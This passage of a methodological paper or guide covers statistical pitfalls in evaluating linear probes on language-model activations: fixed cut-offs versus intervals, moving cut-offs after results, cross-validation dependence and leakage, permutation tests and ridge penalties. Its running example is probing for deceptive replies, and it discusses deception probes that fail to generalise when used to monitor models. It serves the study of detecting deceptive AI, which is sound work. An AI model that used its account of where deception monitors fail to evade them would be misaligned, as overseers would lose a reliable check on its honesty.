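Even a catch rate may be too indirect a measure of what the user wants. Goel and colleagues used their probe to trigger corrections while a model was working, then counted how many wrong answers each method corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the probe's AUC was 0.997, the best method had the model write several continuations and kept the one with the lowest error score. It corrected four answers and made none wrong. Across the models, telling the model to recheck its work, or regenerating the previous step, made about as many answers wrong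 as it corrected. If the researchers had required a method to correct more answers than it made wrong, the same probe could have passed or failed depending on which method it triggered.

### One cut-off or an interval

Recent probing papers differ on whether to set a cut-off. Li and Kim state a minimum effect and explain it, while Zhao requires only significance. Goel and colleagues compare measures of the model's uncertainty against 0.70 and report that none of those shown exceeded it, but they don't explain why they chose that number. Bajwa and Poesio set no cut-off. They report each AUC with a 95% bootstrap interval, calculated by randomly resampling the test examples many times and recalculating the AUC each time. Four papers are too few to show how common each practice is.

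The main argument for confidence intervals is that, with a fixed cut-off, a tiny difference in score can decide whether a probe passes. The best of Bajwa and Poesio's five probes on their larger deception test set had an AUC of 0.706, which passes a cut-off of 0.70, but an AUC of 0.694 would have failed. A standard formula from Hanley and McNeil puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.67 to 0.74, so even 742 examples are too few to determine whether the true value is above or below 0.70.

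In medicine, *Stage-dependent predictors of atrial fibrillation recurrence after catheter ablation* gives an AUC of 0.672 for all 419 patients (interval 0.610 to 0.734) and 0.701 for a model of one subgroup (interval 0.616 to 0.785). A cut-off of 0.70 would accept the second result and reject the first, although their intervals mostly overlap.

With 40 examples split evenly between two classes, as in each scenario of the invented experiment, an AUC of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.54 to 0.86. On Hosmer and Lemeshow's scale, that range runs from "poor" to "excellent". Hanley's method needs only the AUC and the two class sizes, so a reader can calculate the interval even if a paper doesn't report it. *Prognostic models for complete recovery in ischemic stroke* did this for studies that gave no interval.

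The case for a fixed cut-off is that researchers usually have to make a decision. The researcher in the invented experiment has to choose which of her 384 results to follow up, and computing an interval for each doesn't give her a rule for choosing. A cut-off is also easy to write down before the experiment, whereas a researcher who plans only to "look at the intervals" can later describe an interval from 0.49 to 0.81 as either suggestive or inconclusive.

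Researchers can also apply cut-offs to confidence intervals. White and colleagues found unusually few lower confidence limits between 0.54 and 0.55 and unusually many between 0.56 and 0.57. They suspect that some researchers adjusted their analyses because a limit of 0.55 looked too close to chance.

A researcher can apply the cut-off to the lower limit of the AUC's confidence interval. To claim that the true AUC is at least 0.70, she can require the lower limit to exceed 0.70, which takes an observed AUC of about 0.83 with 40 examples. To claim only that there is some signal, she can require it to exceed 0.5, which is nearly the same as a significance test. Either way, she has to state which claim she is testing, which a cut-off of 0.70 on the observed AUC doesn't require.

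### Moving the cut-off after the results

All of these methods require the researcher to fix the rule before she sees the scores it will be applied to. Suppose she announces an AUC cut-off of 0.70 for one scenario with 40 examples, and the probe scores 0.66. She notices that other papers have accepted 0.65, switches to that cut-off, and reports that the probe found the property. An uninformative probe reaches 0.70 about 1.5% of the time and 0.65 about 5% of the time, so her false-positive rate is more than three times what her announced cut-off implied.

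Her false-positive rate may be even higher. If she would have lowered the cut-off to 0.60 to accept a probe that scored 0.61, the rate is about 14%, because an uninformative probe reaches 0.60 that often. This holds even if her probe scores 0.72 and she never has to move the cut-off. The rate depends on the lowest score she would have accepted, which a reader can't find in the paper. A researcher who always puts the cut-off just below her best result has a false-positive rate of 100%.

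Raising a cut-off after seeing the results can also mislead. Suppose the original cut-off is 0.70, a probe for deception scores 0.81, and a control probe for an irrelevant property scores 0.74. Both pass, which is a warning that the deception probe's score may not be evidence of deception either. If researchers then raise the cut-off to 0.75, the control probe no longer passes, and the deception result looks like a discovery.

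Researchers may use data to set a cut-off if they apply it only to other data. Li and Kim's margin is legitimate for positions where a grammatical difference exists, because it comes from a position where none does. A researcher can likewise choose a cut-off using a few scenarios and then apply it only to the others.

Registering a plan in advance lets readers check that researchers set the cut-off before seeing the results. Goel and colleagues registered the hypothesis that a probe signal lasting over several steps of a calculation would predict failure better than the signal's peak. They reported that the data refuted it. Without the registration, they could have tried other definitions of "lasting" until one supported the hypothesis, and readers would not have known. White and colleagues recommend protocols and registered reports for the same reason, but they note that few researchers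 use them and that some who do still change their analysis afterwards. A researcher who finds a mistake in her cut-off can report the result under both the old and new values, then test the new one on fresh examples.

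## How cross-validation folds change the false-positive rate

The researcher in the invented experiment uses 5-fold cross-validation, so high scores occur by chance more often than the simple formulas predict. How she assigns examples to folds and which null distribution she compares her score with matter much more here than the number of folds, which has little effect.

### Five folds, step by step

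The researcher randomly assigns the 20 deceptive and 20 honest replies to five folds, with four of each kind in every fold. Cross-validation then gives her 40 scores from five probes, each trained on the 32 replies outside the fold it scores.

Any two of these probes share 24 of their 32 training replies. If the scenario contains a real signal but the shared replies are atypical, both probes will be poor. Their errors are therefore correlated, so the accuracy over all 40 replies varies more than it would over 40 independent trials.

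Chance scores also spread out when there is no signal, because each reply helps train the probes that score replies in other folds. Suppose two replies in different folds have nearly the same activations. If they happen to have the same label, each one pushes the probe that scores the other towards the right answer, and if their labels differ, towards the wrong one. The probes therefore tend to get both replies right or both wrong, which widens the null distribution. Overlap between the probes' training sets can't explain this, because a good probe and a bad one are equally likely to predict a random label correctly.

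In an extreme case, the 40 replies form 20 such pairs, coin tosses decide all the labels, and each probe copies the label of a reply's near-twin, so the researcher has 20 independent guesses and counts each one twice. The standard deviation of her accuracy rises from 0.079 to 0.112, a factor of √2, and the probability of reaching 0.65 by chance rises from 4.0% to 13%.

Real replies usually have many weak resemblances instead of one near-twin, but the same double counting occurs. Take a probe whose weights are the difference between the two class averages, and leave out its constant. Let $y_i$ be +1 for a deceptive reply and −1 for an honest one, and let $a_i$ be the reply's activations. Up to a scaling factor, the score of reply $i$ is the sum of $y_j\,(a_i \cdot a_j)$ over all replies $j$ in other folds. Multiplying each score by $y_i$ makes it positive when it points the right way. The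 total over all replies is

$$T = \sum_i \; \sum_{j \,\notin\, \text{fold}(i)} y_i\, y_j\,(a_i \cdot a_j)$$

Each pair of replies from different folds appears twice in $T$, with the same value. If each label is set by a coin toss, then for any number of folds $T$ has twice the variance it would have if the 40 terms were independent. The exact factor is different for accuracy and AUC, because accuracy depends only on the signs of the scores and AUC only on their order.

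### Why one run gives no reliable error bar

Estimates of this extra spread from a researcher's own results can be biased. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every possible distribution of the data.

A short calculation shows where the difficulty lies. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the probe labels example $i$ wrongly and 0 otherwise, with $n$ examples in folds of size $m$. Every error has the same mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Two errors in the same fold have covariance $\omega$, and two errors in different folds have covariance $\gamma$. The variance of the cross-validated error rate is then

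$$\frac{\sigma^2 + (m-1)\,\omega + (n-m)\,\gamma}{n}$$

To estimate this variance, the researcher can average products of her errors. The average of $e_i^2$ estimates $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$, the average product within folds estimates $\omega + \mu^2$, and the average product between folds estimates $\gamma + \mu^2$. The weights in the formula add up to 1, so substituting these averages gives the variance plus $\mu^2$. She can't subtract $\mu^2$, because each average combines it with a variance or covariance. More folds or different weights don't help, since there are still four unknowns and only three averages.

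The theorem rules out the common shortcut of running a t-test on the K fold accuracies as if they were independent measurements. Let $v$ be the variance of one fold's accuracy. The t-test's squared standard error is $(v-\gamma)/K$ on average, but the true variance of the mean is $(v-\gamma)/K + \gamma$, so the test leaves out $\gamma$, the covariance between folds. If cross-validation makes the true standard deviation 1.25 times what independence would give, a t-test on five folds at the 0.05 level passes an uninformative probe almost 10% of the time.

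Researchers can still get a valid significance test, because the theorem only concerns estimates that must use a single set of errors and work for every distribution. If they assume there is no signal, they can generate as many new runs as they like and measure the spread directly.

### Two folds, five, ten or forty

The table compares four choices of K for the 40 replies. The last column gives the expected accuracy in an artificial example with a real signal. In that example, the two classes have Gaussian distributions in 50 dimensions, with means two standard deviations apart, and the probe's weights are the difference between the class averages.

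| K | Training replies per probe | Test replies per fold | Training replies two probes share | Fits for all 384 tests | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 768 | 70% |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 24 | 1,920 | 73% |
| 10 | 36 | 4 | 32 | 3,840 | 74% |
| 40 (leave-one-out) | 39 | 1 | 38 | 15,360 | 74% |

With few folds, each probe trains on a small set, so it is weaker and the score underestimates what a probe trained on all 40 replies could do. This bias makes a real signal less likely to reach the cut-off. It doesn't affect a probe with no signal to find, whose expected accuracy is one half whatever the size of its training set.

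The choice of K makes less difference to the variance. Even with K = 2, when the two probes share no training data, each half's labels train the probe that scores the other half, so the double counting remains. Combrisson and Jerbi's noise experiments are consistent with this, except that scores varied more with leave-one-out. Leave-one-out also makes the training classes slightly unequal, which can push scores below chance.

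Computing time rarely limits the number of folds for linear probes, because the researcher runs the language model only once and stores the activations. Five or ten folds are a sensible default. The researcher should choose the number before seeing any scores, because trying several and keeping the best result effectively lowers the cut-off.

### Pooled and averaged AUC

Accuracy is the same whether the researcher counts correct labels over all 40 replies or averages the accuracies of five equal-sized folds. But AUC depends on whether she pools all 40 scores into one ranking or calculates an AUC within each fold and averages the five.

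A fold with four deceptive and four honest replies has only 16 pairs, so its AUC moves in steps of 1/16. Its null standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4+4+1}{12 \cdot 4 \cdot 4}} \approx 0.22$$

An uninformative probe reaches 0.70 on a single fold 17% of the time. If the folds were independent, at least one of the five would do so 61% of the time, so the best fold's score is meaningless as evidence.

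If the five folds were independent, averaging their AUCs would reduce the standard deviation to 0.097, only slightly above the 0.092 for a pooled ranking, even though the folds contain 80 pairs in total and the pooled ranking has 400. The probability of reaching 0.70 by chance is about 2.2% for the average and 1.5% for the pooled AUC. Dependence between folds raises both probabilities.

Pooling can lower the AUC when there is a real signal, because it compares scores from different probes. Each probe has its own weights and constant, so a score of 0.3 in one fold may mean the same as 0.8 in another. Suppose every probe ranks its own eight replies perfectly, but the constants differ so much that the folds' scores don't overlap. The deceptive reply then scores higher in all 80 pairs within folds but in only half of the 320 pairs between folds. The pooled AUC is 240/400, or 0.60, which is below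 the cut-off of 0.70, while the averaged AUC is 1.

Real probes trained on mostly the same data seldom differ this much. The researcher can reduce the problem by rescaling each probe's scores by their mean and spread on its training replies before pooling. With leave-one-out she has to pool, because a fold with one reply contains no pairs. Either method is defensible if she picks it in advance and also uses it for her null distribution.

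### How large the effect is in practice

Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, simulated the classification of random data under different cross-validation schemes. The accuracies did not follow the binomial distribution, so the researchers concluded that the binomial test is unsuitable for cross-validated results. The permutation test still worked. Combrisson and Jerbi found close agreement between binomial and shuffled-label thresholds, but the two results are compatible because the gap between the thresholds depends on how strongly the examples in a data set influence each other's labels.

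A cross-validated accuracy can also be far from the true one. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) reports that in brain-imaging data the 5th and 95th percentiles of this error were at least 10 percentage points from zero, whichever cross-validation strategy the analysts used. A probe with a true accuracy of 0.55 could therefore score 0.65 or more about one time in 20. The invented experiment is unlikely to do better, since even with 40 independent test examples the error for a probe near chance would range 13 points each way.

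Hai and Li measured the effect for language-model probes. Their usual procedure is logistic regression with a ridge penalty and 5-fold cross-validation, repeated with five random seeds that each split the examples differently. They pool the scores for each seed into one AUC, then average the five AUCs. In a calibration experiment called E9, they replaced the model's activations with random noise that contained no information about the labels and kept everything else the same. They ran it 1,000 times in most settings and 400 times in those with the most dimensions, with 100 to 1,000 examples per run.

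The average AUC stayed within 0.007 of 0.5, so cross-validation did not shift the centre of the null distribution. It did widen the distribution, making the standard deviation of the AUC 1.17 to 1.31 times the value from the standard formula ($\sigma_0$ in the table). The table shows how often three versions of the test, all with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, gave a false positive on noise.

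| Standard deviation the test assumes | False-positive rate | Rate with duplicated examples |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_0/\sqrt{5}$ (five seeds count as independent) | 22–32% | 37% |
| $\sigma_0$ (standard formula) | 6.7–11.0% | 22% |
| $1.4\,\sigma_0$ (calibrated) | 1.7–4.1% | 12% |

The top row comes from an earlier version of their procedure, which treated the five seeds as five independent experiments. A new seed only assigns the same replies to different folds. If deceptive replies happen to have slightly larger values in some dimension, that chance difference is present in every split, so averaging over seeds removes the noise due to the choice of split but not the noise due to the sample. If the true spread is 1.2 times $\sigma_0$ and the test assumes $\sigma_0/\sqrt{5}$, the test underestimates the spread by a factor of 2.7, which gives a false-positive rate of 27%, in agreement with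 the measurements.

Hai and Li chose the multiplier 1.4 to cover the largest factor they had measured in valid settings, with some margin. This makes the test somewhat too strict in those settings, so it will miss some weak signals. The last column comes from a deliberately invalid setting, in which they drew 1,000 examples from a pool of 680, so some appeared more than once. The null standard deviation there was 1.92 times the standard value, and even the calibrated test failed.

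If the factors of 1.17 to 1.31 also held for the invented experiment, an uninformative probe would reach a pooled AUC of 0.70 between 3% and 5% of the time, instead of 1.5%. In the worst case, the researcher would need a cut-off of about 0.76 to bring the rate back to 1.5%. These figures are rough because she has fewer examples than any of Hai and Li's runs, over five times as many dimensions, and real activations rather than random noise. She can avoid the correction by testing on a single held-out set, where the standard formula is exact, but setting aside half of her 40 replies would raise the AUC's standard deviation to 0.13.

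### When related examples end up in different folds

The dependence described so far makes chance scores more variable but leaves them centred on 0.5. Leakage, which occurs when a training fold contains an example closely related to a test example, shifts that centre because the probe can get the test label right by recognising the similarity.

Suppose the 40 replies are 20 replies and a paraphrase of each, with the same label as the original. If the researcher assigns them to folds at random within each class, a reply and its paraphrase have a 16 in 19 chance of landing in different folds. A probe that recognises paraphrases but cannot detect deception would classify those replies correctly and guess the rest, giving it an expected accuracy of 0.92, enough to pass almost any cut-off.

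Related examples can be paraphrases, several replies from one conversation, or prompts that fill the same template with different names. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for brain recordings in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data*. Trials from the same person or session, or with similar stimuli, form subgroups within a class. A classifier can use these subgroups to raise its accuracy even when the two conditions don't differ.

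Matched pairs can have the opposite effect. If the two texts in each pair are nearly identical but have opposite labels, and they end up in different folds, a probe that matches a test text to its partner in the training data predicts the wrong label. A real signal may then fail the cut-off.

The standard remedy is grouped cross-validation, in which the researcher assigns every example to a group, such as its source reply, conversation or template, and keeps each group in a single fold. Hai and Li did this with sentences they generated from 340 contexts, each a combination of a sentence frame and a profession, trait or activity. All sentences with the same context went into the same fold, and so did the two members of a pair such as "man" and "woman".

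Hai and Li also ran random folds on the same data, which raised the AUC by at most 0.011 over grouped folds. Their study's design almost guaranteed a small effect, because each context appears with both labels, so recognising the context doesn't help a probe guess the label. They still recommend grouped folds for naturally collected text, which lacks this balance. They suggest using the gap between random and grouped scores as a quick measure of leakage.

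Grouping doesn't restore the sample size lost to paraphrases, so the null distribution is still wider than the formula for 40 replies gives.

It also can't remove a feature that all the groups share. Bajwa and Poesio kept pairs together when they used 5-fold cross-validation to choose a layer for their deception probes. Each pair contained the same true statement, cut off before its end, under two system prompts, one calling the assistant honest and the other calling it deceptive. The cross-validated AUC at the chosen layer was 1.000. The best AUC was 0.992 on a separate test set where the system prompt again made the difference between honest and deceptive examples, but 0.706, as mentioned earlier, on the set where the replies themselves differed. Every training pair had the same contrast between system prompts, so no division of the pairs into folds could have revealed that the probes depended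 on it.

A stricter division leaves out a whole scenario. The researcher trains on 11 of her 12 scenarios (440 examples), tests on the 40 examples from the twelfth, and repeats this for each scenario. No paraphrase, template or topic specific to the test scenario can then leak into training. A single probe, trained only on the other scenarios, also scores all 40 test examples, so the binomial and AUC formulas apply to each scenario again, as long as its examples are independent. The 12 results still depend on each other because any two probes share 10 of their 11 training scenarios.

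Folds within a scenario test whether the activations in that scenario separate deceptive from honest replies, whereas leaving the scenario out tests whether a direction learned from other scenarios does so. A model could represent a bluff in a negotiation differently from a false report about a failed task, and a probe could then do well within each scenario and fail on every new one. A researcher who plans to monitor a model in unfamiliar situations therefore needs the stricter test of leaving scenarios out. Grouped folds within a scenario are the right choice if she only wants to know whether it contains any signal. Small scenarios also give very coarse results. With two deceptive and two honest examples, the AUC can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

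### The permutation test as an algorithm

All these corrections depend on the data set, the probe and the folds. A permutation test takes them into account by running the researcher's own procedure on data where she has removed the link between activations and labels:

1. Run the complete cross-validation with the true labels and record the score, for example the pooled AUC.
2. Shuffle the labels and leave the activations as they are.
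3. Run the complete cross-validation again, with new probes for every fold, and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ null scores.
5. Calculate the p-value as before, $p = (1+b)/(B+1)$, where $b$ is the number of null scores at least as high as the observed score.

The 1 in the numerator counts the true labelling as one of the possible labellings. If there is no signal, the observed score is equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so p is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Without the added 1, a score higher than every null score would have a p-value of exactly zero, which can't be justified with a finite number of shuffles.

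Step 3 has to repeat the balancing of classes within folds, as well as any choice of λ or layer that used the labels. Keeping the original 40 probe scores and shuffling only the labels isn't enough, because the scores then no longer depend on the labels they are compared with. This produces the standard formula's null distribution, which is too narrow.

Repeated splits do not inflate the false-positive rate of a permutation test, provided the null scores are computed the same way as the real score. Zhao averaged the result over 20 random splits and used the same 20 splits for every shuffle. The average is less noisy than the result from a single split, and the test does not assume that the splits are independent.

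With 999 shuffles, five folds and 384 combinations of scenario and layer, the researcher fits 1.92 million probes. This is feasible for small linear probes on stored activations. The random error in the p-value has a standard deviation of about 0.007 when the true value is 0.05, so she should run more shuffles if a result lands close to her limit.

### Shuffling within pairs and groups

Shuffling labels freely is valid only if every arrangement would be equally likely without a signal. Related examples break this condition. With the 20 replies and their paraphrases, free shuffling usually gives a reply and its paraphrase different labels, so recognising paraphrases no longer helps the probe. The null scores therefore centre on one half, which makes the leaked accuracy of 0.92 look highly significant. The researcher should instead shuffle labels between whole groups, so that a reply and its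 paraphrase always get the same label and the leak raises the null scores as much as the true score.

With matched pairs, the researcher should toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two labels. Each class then always contains one version of every text, as in the real data. Shuffling the labels freely would put both versions of some texts in the same class, so differences in topic would add to the spread of the null scores. The test would then usually be too strict and miss real signals.

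A researcher who combines scenarios with different shares of deceptive replies should shuffle the labels within each scenario. Suppose 30 of 40 replies are deceptive in one scenario and 10 of 40 in another. A probe that only distinguishes the two scenarios has an accuracy and AUC of 0.75. Shuffling within scenarios keeps those shares, so the null scores can include this advantage. Shuffling all 80 labels together would remove the advantage from the null scores and make the probe look informative.

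Shuffling labels by group can leave very few arrangements. If the 40 replies come from eight conversations, four entirely deceptive and four entirely honest, there are 70 ways to assign the labels. Reversing every label reverses the probe's weights and gives the same AUC, so at least two of the 70 arrangements match the observed score, and the p-value can't fall below about 0.029. With six conversations, three of each kind, there are 20 arrangements and the lowest possible p-value is 0.10. No probe could then be significant at the 0.05 level without more conversations, however many replies each one contains.

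## How ridge regularisation interacts with folds and cut-offs

A permutation test works with any ridge penalty, but the researcher still has to choose the penalty's strength, λ. If she fixes λ in advance and balances the classes in every fold, her choice mainly affects which real signals reach the cut-off. If she tries several values and keeps the best-scoring one, uninformative probes pass more often. With unbalanced folds, a large λ can push even a good probe's score far below chance.

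### Perfect training accuracy on any labels

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit any of the more than four billion ways to label 32 replies as deceptive or honest. Giving each reply a chosen score means solving 32 linear equations with 4,097 unknowns (the weights and the constant). These equations have a solution for any choice of scores unless the activation vectors line up in some special way, such as two of them being identical. For larger samples, a counting theorem published by Thomas Cover in 1965 implies that, barring such alignments, a probe of this size can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 examples and half of all labellings of 8,194.

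Without a penalty, the researcher's probes will reach 100% accuracy on their 32 training replies whether the labels are true, shuffled or assigned at random, so she can't use training accuracy to judge whether the probes detect deception.

Perfect separation is common in practice. In *RAPTOR*, a paper on tuning the ridge penalty, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for it at 28 layers on each of six datasets and found a linear classifier with no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. They treat this as a rough check because some of the fits did not converge.

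Once a logistic regression probe separates the classes in its training data, doubling its weights and constant always lowers the training loss, so the weights can grow without limit. A ridge penalty prevents this because, beyond some size, larger weights add more to the penalty than they take off the training loss.

### What λ does to the weights

The algebra is simplest for a probe that predicts labels of +1 (deceptive) and −1 (honest) by least squares. Ridge regression chooses the weights and constant that minimise

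$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot a_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training activations, each minus the training average, and let $y$ be the list of labels. The solution is

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

and the constant $b$ makes the average training score equal the average training label. The penalty doesn't apply to $b$.

The penalty does not shrink everything equally. The training activations vary a lot along some directions and little along others. Let $d_i^2$ be the sum of their squared deviations along the $i$-th principal direction. Ridge regression keeps a fraction $d_i^2/(d_i^2+\lambda)$ of the unpenalised fit along that direction. The sum of these fractions is the probe's effective degrees of freedom:

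$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda) = \sum_i \frac{d_i^2}{d_i^2 + \lambda}$$

For example, suppose the activations vary along three directions, with $d_i^2$ equal to 100, 10 and 1.

| λ | Kept where $d^2=100$ | Kept where $d^2=10$ | Kept where $d^2=1$ | Effective degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

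The researcher's probe has 4,096 weights, but its 32 training replies vary along at most 31 independent directions, so its effective degrees of freedom can't exceed 31, plus one for the constant.

A value such as λ = 10 is hard to interpret without knowing the exact objective and the scale of the activations. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) divides the squared error by the number of training examples, so with 32 examples its λ of 10 is equivalent to 320 in the formula above. If the activations at one layer are ten times as large as at another, the same λ is effectively 100 times weaker at the layer with the larger activations. Because $d_i^2$ grows with the training set, a fixed λ also shrinks the weights more with two folds, which leave 20 training replies, than with ten, which leave 36.

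### When a weak penalty does most harm

A larger λ can raise the held-out score if deceptive and honest replies differ along directions in which the activations vary a lot, because it then removes mostly noise. If the replies differ along a direction with little variation, a larger λ removes the signal as well.

Hastie and colleagues analyse what happens without a penalty. When several sets of weights fit the training data equally well, they take the one with the smallest squared size, which is the limit of ridge regression as λ approaches zero. In their simplest model, the $p$ features are independent and equally variable, and the response is a linear function of them plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If $r^2$ is the squared size of the true weights and $\gamma = p/n$ is the ratio of features to training examples, then for large $n$ and $p$ the squared prediction error (beyond the noise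 in the response itself) is

$$\begin{cases} \sigma^2 \dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } \gamma < 1 \\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\right) + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \text{if } \gamma > 1 \end{cases}$$

Both expressions go to infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1. When there are about as many features as examples, the probe can only just fit the noise exactly, and it needs very large weights to do so. Accuracy and AUC are bounded, but they fall towards chance because noise dominates the weights.

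More training data can therefore make an unpenalised probe worse. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $r^2 = 5$ and 4,096 features, ignoring the features gives an error of 5, training on 2,560 examples gives 3.5, and training on 4,608 gives 8. An experimenter with 5,120 examples would train on 2,560 with two folds, 4,096 with five, and 4,608 with ten. At 4,096, the error given by the formula goes to infinity. If she noticed only that her score changed with the number of folds, she might blame cross-validation for a problem that a reasonable penalty would fix.

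With 32 training replies and 4,096 dimensions, the invented experiment is far from that point, but the formula still gives an error of 4.97, hardly better than ignoring the activations. Even without noise, the sign of the probe's prediction would be right only about 53% of the time. The researcher could also recreate the problem by keeping just 32 of the 4,096 dimensions and fitting them without a penalty.

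Real activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, which can make small samples more useful than this model implies. Hastie and colleagues prove that the best λ in the simple model is above zero, and that ridge regression with this λ beats the unpenalised fit at every ratio of features to examples. But in another model, where a few hidden factors drive the features and the response, the best λ approaches zero when features greatly outnumber examples, so no single λ can be right for every dataset.

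### Passing on AUC and failing on accuracy

Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the order of the scores, so it leaves the AUC of a single probe unchanged. As λ grows, the weights approach $X^\top y/\lambda$, which, with balanced classes, points in the same direction as the difference between the class averages. Raising λ further shrinks the weights but barely changes their direction, so the AUC settles at that of a mean-difference probe instead of falling to 0.5.

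Accuracy also depends on the constant term. Suppose a training set has 15 deceptive replies (labelled +1) and 17 honest ones (labelled −1), which can easily happen if the researcher doesn't balance the classes across folds. The average label is −0.06, and as λ grows, all the scores gather around that value. Because her decision threshold is zero, a large enough λ puts every score below it, and the probe classifies every reply as honest.

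Suppose that at some already large λ, the scores of honest and deceptive held-out replies follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, whose centres are 0.24 apart. The AUC is 0.80 and the accuracy is 0.72, so the probe passes both of her cut-offs. If she multiplies λ by ten, the distances between scores shrink by a factor of ten. The AUC is still 0.80, but nearly every score is now below zero, so the probe classifies almost every reply as honest. If half the held-out replies are deceptive, its accuracy is 0.50, and it fails the accuracy cut-off of 0.65 even though its scores contain as much information about deception as before.

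The researcher can avoid this by balancing the classes in each training set, or by placing the decision threshold midway between the two classes' average training scores. She should not choose the threshold that gives the best accuracy on the test replies, because that would let chance raise the score.

### Scores far below chance

Leave-one-out cross-validation on 20 deceptive and 20 honest replies makes the training classes unequal. If the held-out reply is deceptive, the other 39 contain 19 deceptive and 20 honest replies, and their average label is −0.026. If it is honest, the average is +0.026. With a very large λ, the probe gives each held-out reply a score almost exactly equal to this average. It therefore labels all 40 replies wrongly and scores the deceptive reply lower in all 400 deceptive-honest pairs, so the accuracy and pooled AUC are both 0.

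A real signal protects against this only if it moves the scores by more than the constant does. The table uses the same bell curves as before and ignores small differences in training-set size. "Stratified" folds have the same share of each class as the whole dataset.

| Penalty | Accuracy, stratified folds | AUC, stratified folds | Accuracy, leave-one-out | Pooled AUC, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
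| λ | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 10λ | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 100λ | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With five stratified folds, each training set has 16 replies of each kind, so the average label is zero and the constant favours neither class. Five unstratified random folds are less biased than leave-one-out, but still biased. With a very large λ, the probe gives every reply in a fold the label that is more common in the training set, which is the rarer one in that fold, so the expected accuracy is 0.38. A researcher who wants training sets almost as large as in leave-one-out can hold out one deceptive and one honest reply at a time.

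Stratification removes the bias caused by the labels, but the activations can cause a similar effect. In *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) ran classifiers on artificial datasets that varied in amount of signal and number of examples. Many accuracies were below chance when both the sample and the apparent signal were small. They attribute this to the test fold and training set being parts of the same sample. Suppose the deceptive and honest replies have equal averages across all 40 replies. If the deceptive replies average higher than the honest ones in a test fold, they must average lower in the training set. A mean-difference probe then learns the wrong direction for that fold, and the same happens in all the other folds.

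This makes scores slightly below chance common even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the activations vary along only one direction, the researcher uses five stratified folds, and each fold's difference between the class averages follows a bell curve around zero. In about 63% of runs without a signal, a mean-difference probe will score the positive class lower than the negative class, averaged over the held-out folds. The gap between the classes is typically larger in the other runs, where it has the correct sign, so it averages to zero over many runs. When the activations vary by similar amounts along many directions, the two kinds of run are about equally common.

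An AUC of 0.20 is not evidence of a signal that the researcher could use by reversing the probe. With leave-one-out and a very large λ, a probe gets an AUC of 0 even on noise, and reversing it would give a perfect 1. A permutation test with the same λ and folds catches this, because every shuffle also gives an AUC of 0 and the p-value is 1. *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* (Jamalabadi and colleagues, 2016) recommends reporting p-values and null distributions from permutation tests, not just accuracy. A blog post about the paper agrees, although it describes some of the paper's null distributions as very oddly shaped.

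### Choosing λ by its score

The researcher may try several values of λ and keep the one with the highest cross-validated score. This is a sensible way to choose λ, since Hastie and colleagues prove that, for large samples, ridge regression tuned by leave-one-out cross-validation predicts as well as it would with the best possible λ. But the winning score is a poor estimate of how well the chosen probe will do on new data, because it is the highest of several noisy scores.

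By the simple binomial calculation, an uninformative probe reaches her accuracy cut-off of 0.65 about 4% of the time. If she tried five values of λ and their scores were independent, at least one would reach it about 19% of the time. Probes with similar penalties make similar predictions, so the true chance is between these two figures.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the problem on data much like hers. They simulated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 20 examples per class and 6,000 features imitating measurements of gene activity. The classes had identical distributions, so no classifier could do better than chance on new examples.

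One of Varma and Simon's classifiers, shrunken centroids, pulls both class averages towards the overall average, then assigns each example to the class with the nearest average. They chose the amount of pull that gave the lowest error in 10-fold cross-validation, and that error was below 30% (an accuracy above 70%) in 18.5% of the datasets. Their other classifier was a support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. It used the three features that best separated each training set, and they tuned two of its settings by leave-one-out cross-validation. Its error was below 30% in 38% of the datasets. On independent test data, the tuned classifiers did no better than chance.

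Coin tosses would get more than 70% of 40 labels right only 0.3% of the time. Tuning doesn't account for the whole difference, since cross-validation also widens the null distribution. Neither classifier was a ridge probe. Varma and Simon note that tuning fewer settings may reduce the bias, so a search over λ alone may inflate scores less than the two-setting search did. Still, their results show that a tuned classifier can easily pass a 0.70 accuracy cut-off on noise with 40 examples.

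Nested cross-validation removes most of the bias by choosing λ without the replies that will test it. In the invented experiment, it works like this:

1. Set aside one of the five folds, which has eight replies.
2. Divide the other 32 replies into four stratified inner folds, and calculate a cross-validated score for each λ.
3. Train a probe on all 32 replies with the λ that scored best.
4. Score the eight replies from step 1 with this probe.
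5. Repeat for the other four folds, then calculate the accuracy and AUC from the 40 scores.

Varma and Simon found that the nested estimate was very close to the error on independent data, both for noise and for datasets in which ten of the 6,000 features really differed between the classes. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that the statistician Stone described the same procedure before Varma and Simon, and credits them with showing how large the bias can be in practice.

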